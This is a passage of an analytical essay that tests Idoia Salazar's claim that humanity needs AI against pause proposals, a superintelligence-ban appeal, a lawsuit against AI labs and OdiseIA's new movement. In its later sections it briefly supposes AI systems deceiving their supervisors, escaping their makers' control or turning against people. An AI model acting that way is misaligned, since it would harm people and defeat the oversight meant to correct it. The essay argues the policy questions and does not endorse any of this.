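4. So humanity will disappear if it does not make use of AI.

Only the claim about the best technologies comes directly from Casado's summary of Salazar's view. The others are assumptions behind the headline, and headline writers tend to make views sound stronger, so it would be unfair to hold her to every word.

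The claim about survival is the weakest. Climate change or a pandemic could kill an enormous number of people without killing everybody, and humanity may survive a problem it fails to solve. Euronews' *Un panel determina los 2 escenarios más plausibles de extinción masiva* (2026) reported in October that a panel had picked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the most plausible routes to mass extinction. Ranking events that have never happened is informed guesswork. But if the panel is even roughly right, AI is a threat as well as a remedy, and an argument that considers only the remedy is incomplete.

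Salazar could reply that malicious use is a human failing, which fits her earlier statement that the danger is how people use AI and not AI itself. Canton would presumably agree. But this view does not settle whether AI development should pause. What a malicious person can do with a model depends on the model's capabilities, so someone who worries only about misuse still has a reason to want more powerful models to arrive slowly. The same person might want them to arrive quickly if defenders would gain more from them than attackers would.

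Her argument is much stronger when it leaves out extinction. If AI helps doctors find diseases earlier or engineers waste less energy, a society that refuses to use it will lose lives it could have saved. People who are frightened of AI can easily overlook this serious harm, which is a good reason not to give AI up.

### Does it count against a pause?

The pause letter, however, was about pausing the training of more powerful systems, not giving up existing ones. Whether Salazar's argument applies to the letter depends on what she meant by "the best technologies".

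If she meant the best that exist, a pause takes nothing away. OdiseIA's own work is a fair example. Its 2026 hackathon, which it ran with Google and Fundación Pablo VI, looked for ways of using AI to help vulnerable groups, and nine winning teams received training and guidance to get their projects going. Salazar used the occasion to stress the positive side of the technology. Teams like these build on models that somebody has already trained, and they could carry on doing so through a pause of any length. (Google's part in the event is worth knowing, since a pause would have bound its own laboratories, but it is thin evidence about why Salazar thinks what she thinks.)

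Much of the AI that scientists use would also have been exempt from the pause. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less computing power to train than GPT-4. But scientists have since begun using general-purpose models for much more of their work, so a pause in 2026 would hinder research more than one in 2023 would have.

If she meant the best technologies that people could build, her argument does count against a pause, because delaying training also delays whatever the next models would do for medicine or the climate. How much it counts depends partly on the number of lives at stake. Suppose the next generation of models would save 100,000 lives a month, a figure invented for this example. A six-month delay would then lead to 600,000 more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on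 average, if it lowered the chance of everybody dying by more than about one in 13,000.

One in 13,000 is a small reduction, and people who take extinction seriously will think it easy to achieve. But if a pause achieved nothing, those 600,000 lives would have been lost for no gain. The dispute is therefore about whether laboratories and governments would use the time well, which Oliver and the Future of Life Institute already disagreed about in 2023. Salazar's premises about climate change and disease do not help decide this.

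They affect how urgent the matter is. Climate change does its damage over decades, so a six-month delay will rarely decide the outcome. A pandemic supports her argument better, since one that began during the pause would need a response before the pause ended. Governments could write an exception for this into the pause, although every exception gives laboratories another reason to keep training.

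### Pauses that last, or that only some keep

A six-month halt may not stay temporary, because an official would have to declare the danger over before training could resume. People would blame that official if something then went wrong, but nobody would blame them for a medicine that never appeared because the halt continued. Anyone who shares Salazar's view of what AI can do has good reason to fear this.

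Newer campaigners want a halt with no fixed end. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety reported on it, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. In polling released with the appeal, about two in three US adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work and that it would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division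 in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Salazar does not appear to have commented on the appeal or the lawsuit.

Her argument is stronger against the 2025 appeal than against the pause letter, because the postponed benefits add up for as long as a prohibition lasts, which would be forever if scientists never reached a consensus. But the prohibition would cover only superintelligence. To use her argument against it, Salazar would have to hold that only superintelligence can deal with climate change and health crises, and she claimed far less than that in September.

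The lawsuit raises a different difficulty, because if the plaintiffs won, the court's order would bind five American companies and leave laboratories elsewhere free to continue. Such an uneven halt could be worse than none. The world would lose some of the benefit that Salazar wants, and the most powerful models would come from the laboratories that had not stopped, with no reason to expect them to be more careful. The pause letter called for a halt that included "all key actors" for this reason, but it could not compel them to take part.

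By late September 2026, two of those actors, Anthropic and OpenAI, had called for a slower pace for their own models and asked for an exemption from antitrust law, according to El Salto's *El cártel del miedo y cómo Pedro Sánchez compró el pánico* (2026). Without an exemption, competition authorities may treat an agreement between rival laboratories to slow down as an illegal cartel.

El Salto took the request as proof of bad faith. It argued that the two companies had turned a danger they had created into a business, and that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had fallen for it by building Spain's strategy around "frontier models", a category the industry had invented. The article pointed out that shares in chipmakers had sunk after the call and those in cybersecurity firms had soared. But this is weak evidence of a plot, since the gains in cybersecurity shares go to those firms' shareholders,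 not to Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip shares would also be expected to fall if investors believed the laboratories meant to train less.

A better reason for suspicion is that the leading companies have the most to gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position. A regulator could allow for this by granting the exemption only for agreements it can inspect. It has also become harder to argue, as critics of the letter could in 2023, that no leading laboratory would ever want to slow down. If two of them will stop only when their rivals do, the obstacle is coordination, and Salazar's argument about the benefits of AI is not a reason to leave that obstacle in place.

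### From alarm to action

On 5 October, two weeks after the interview, OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good launched what they called an international movement, OdiseIA4Human, with Salazar as its spokesperson. They wanted people to move "from alarm to action" and to talk about AI with less "paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility. Salazar said in OdiseIA's press release that people had been right to spend years talking about the risks of AI, and that society now needed to agree on the future it wants and work to make AI an ally.

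This position is more careful than the September headline because she concedes that the people who were worried had a point. But fear probably wasn't paralysing anyone. In the weeks before the launch, people who were afraid had been unusually active, and two of the leading laboratories had asked for permission to slow down.

The movement's main idea is what OdiseIA calls human–human alignment. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act on the goals and values people intend it to have. OdiseIA argued that before people ask that of a machine, they must settle which values they want to protect, what limits to set and what future to build. Only then, it said, can there be an alliance between humans and AI, with ethics, supervision and human values in the design from the start.

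This view has some merit. A laboratory that gets its model to follow instructions perfectly must still decide whose instructions count, and people can fairly complain that a handful of companies now decide this for everyone else.

Settling values before working on machines, however, has two problems. First, people have always argued about values, and the work on machines would never begin if it had to wait for them to agree. OdiseIA presumably wants only enough agreement to set some limits, of the kind European legislators reached in the AI Act. Second, even complete agreement on values would not remove the danger behind the extinction warnings. Hardly anyone disputes that an AI system should not kill people or deceive those who supervise it. The difficulty is making sure that a powerful model stays within even these limits.

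If people ought to agree on limits before they ask machines to respect them, it seems natural to hold back the most powerful machines until they have agreed on some. The signatories of the pause letter reasoned in much the same way about safety protocols. OdiseIA, however, did not ask anyone to stop training or propose a limit of its own. It opened its press release by declaring that using AI is no longer optional, so the only question left is how to live with it. But people can accept that they will live with AI and still disagree about how soon the next model should arrive.

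The planned activities are mostly about jobs:

- A report will examine trends and scenarios for AI's effect on work from 2027 to 2030, with a look ahead to 2035.
- A competition will invite people to invent professions that combine human abilities with AI. It takes in the existing GENIA awards, which come from a university chair in generative AI at CEU San Pablo, where Salazar teaches, and from Deloitte, OdiseIA's partner in the contract for the national seal.
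- A summit on 23 February 2027 will present research, practical experience and the competition's finalists.
- An international community will be open to anyone who wants to contribute to responsible AI.

These are sensible activities for an observatory of social impact, and many more people will worry about their jobs in 2030 than about extinction. But these activities address a different concern from the one in the September newspapers. A teacher who came to the summit afraid that laboratories might lose control of a model would learn about new professions but, judging by the announced programme, would hear little about whether that fear was justified. Salazar may take up the subject elsewhere. OdiseIA4Good also announced in October that she would give a keynote at the Caribbean AI Summit in Puerto Rico on the challenges of ethical and agentic AI. Agentic systems carry out tasks on their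 own, so controlling them is a practical matter.

### Affection and control

On 4 December, Salazar warned that models can simulate empathy and affection and that people should not mistake their answers for emotions. Her warning, in an article by Raúl Casado for EFEminista, a news site of the agency EFE, returned to the subject of her 2023 article about whether a robot could love.

If Salazar is right that a machine only calculates, it can neither hate people nor care about them. The absence of hatred is therefore limited reassurance about extinction, because nothing resembling affection will stop a system when its calculations come out against the people around it. Those people will have to rely on how well its makers have built and tested it.

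Simulated affection also makes supervision harder. Salazar observed in 2023 that humans tend to trust AI too much, and a program that seems fond of its user encourages even more trust. A person who believes a chatbot cares about them is less able to notice when its advice is wrong and less willing to switch it off.
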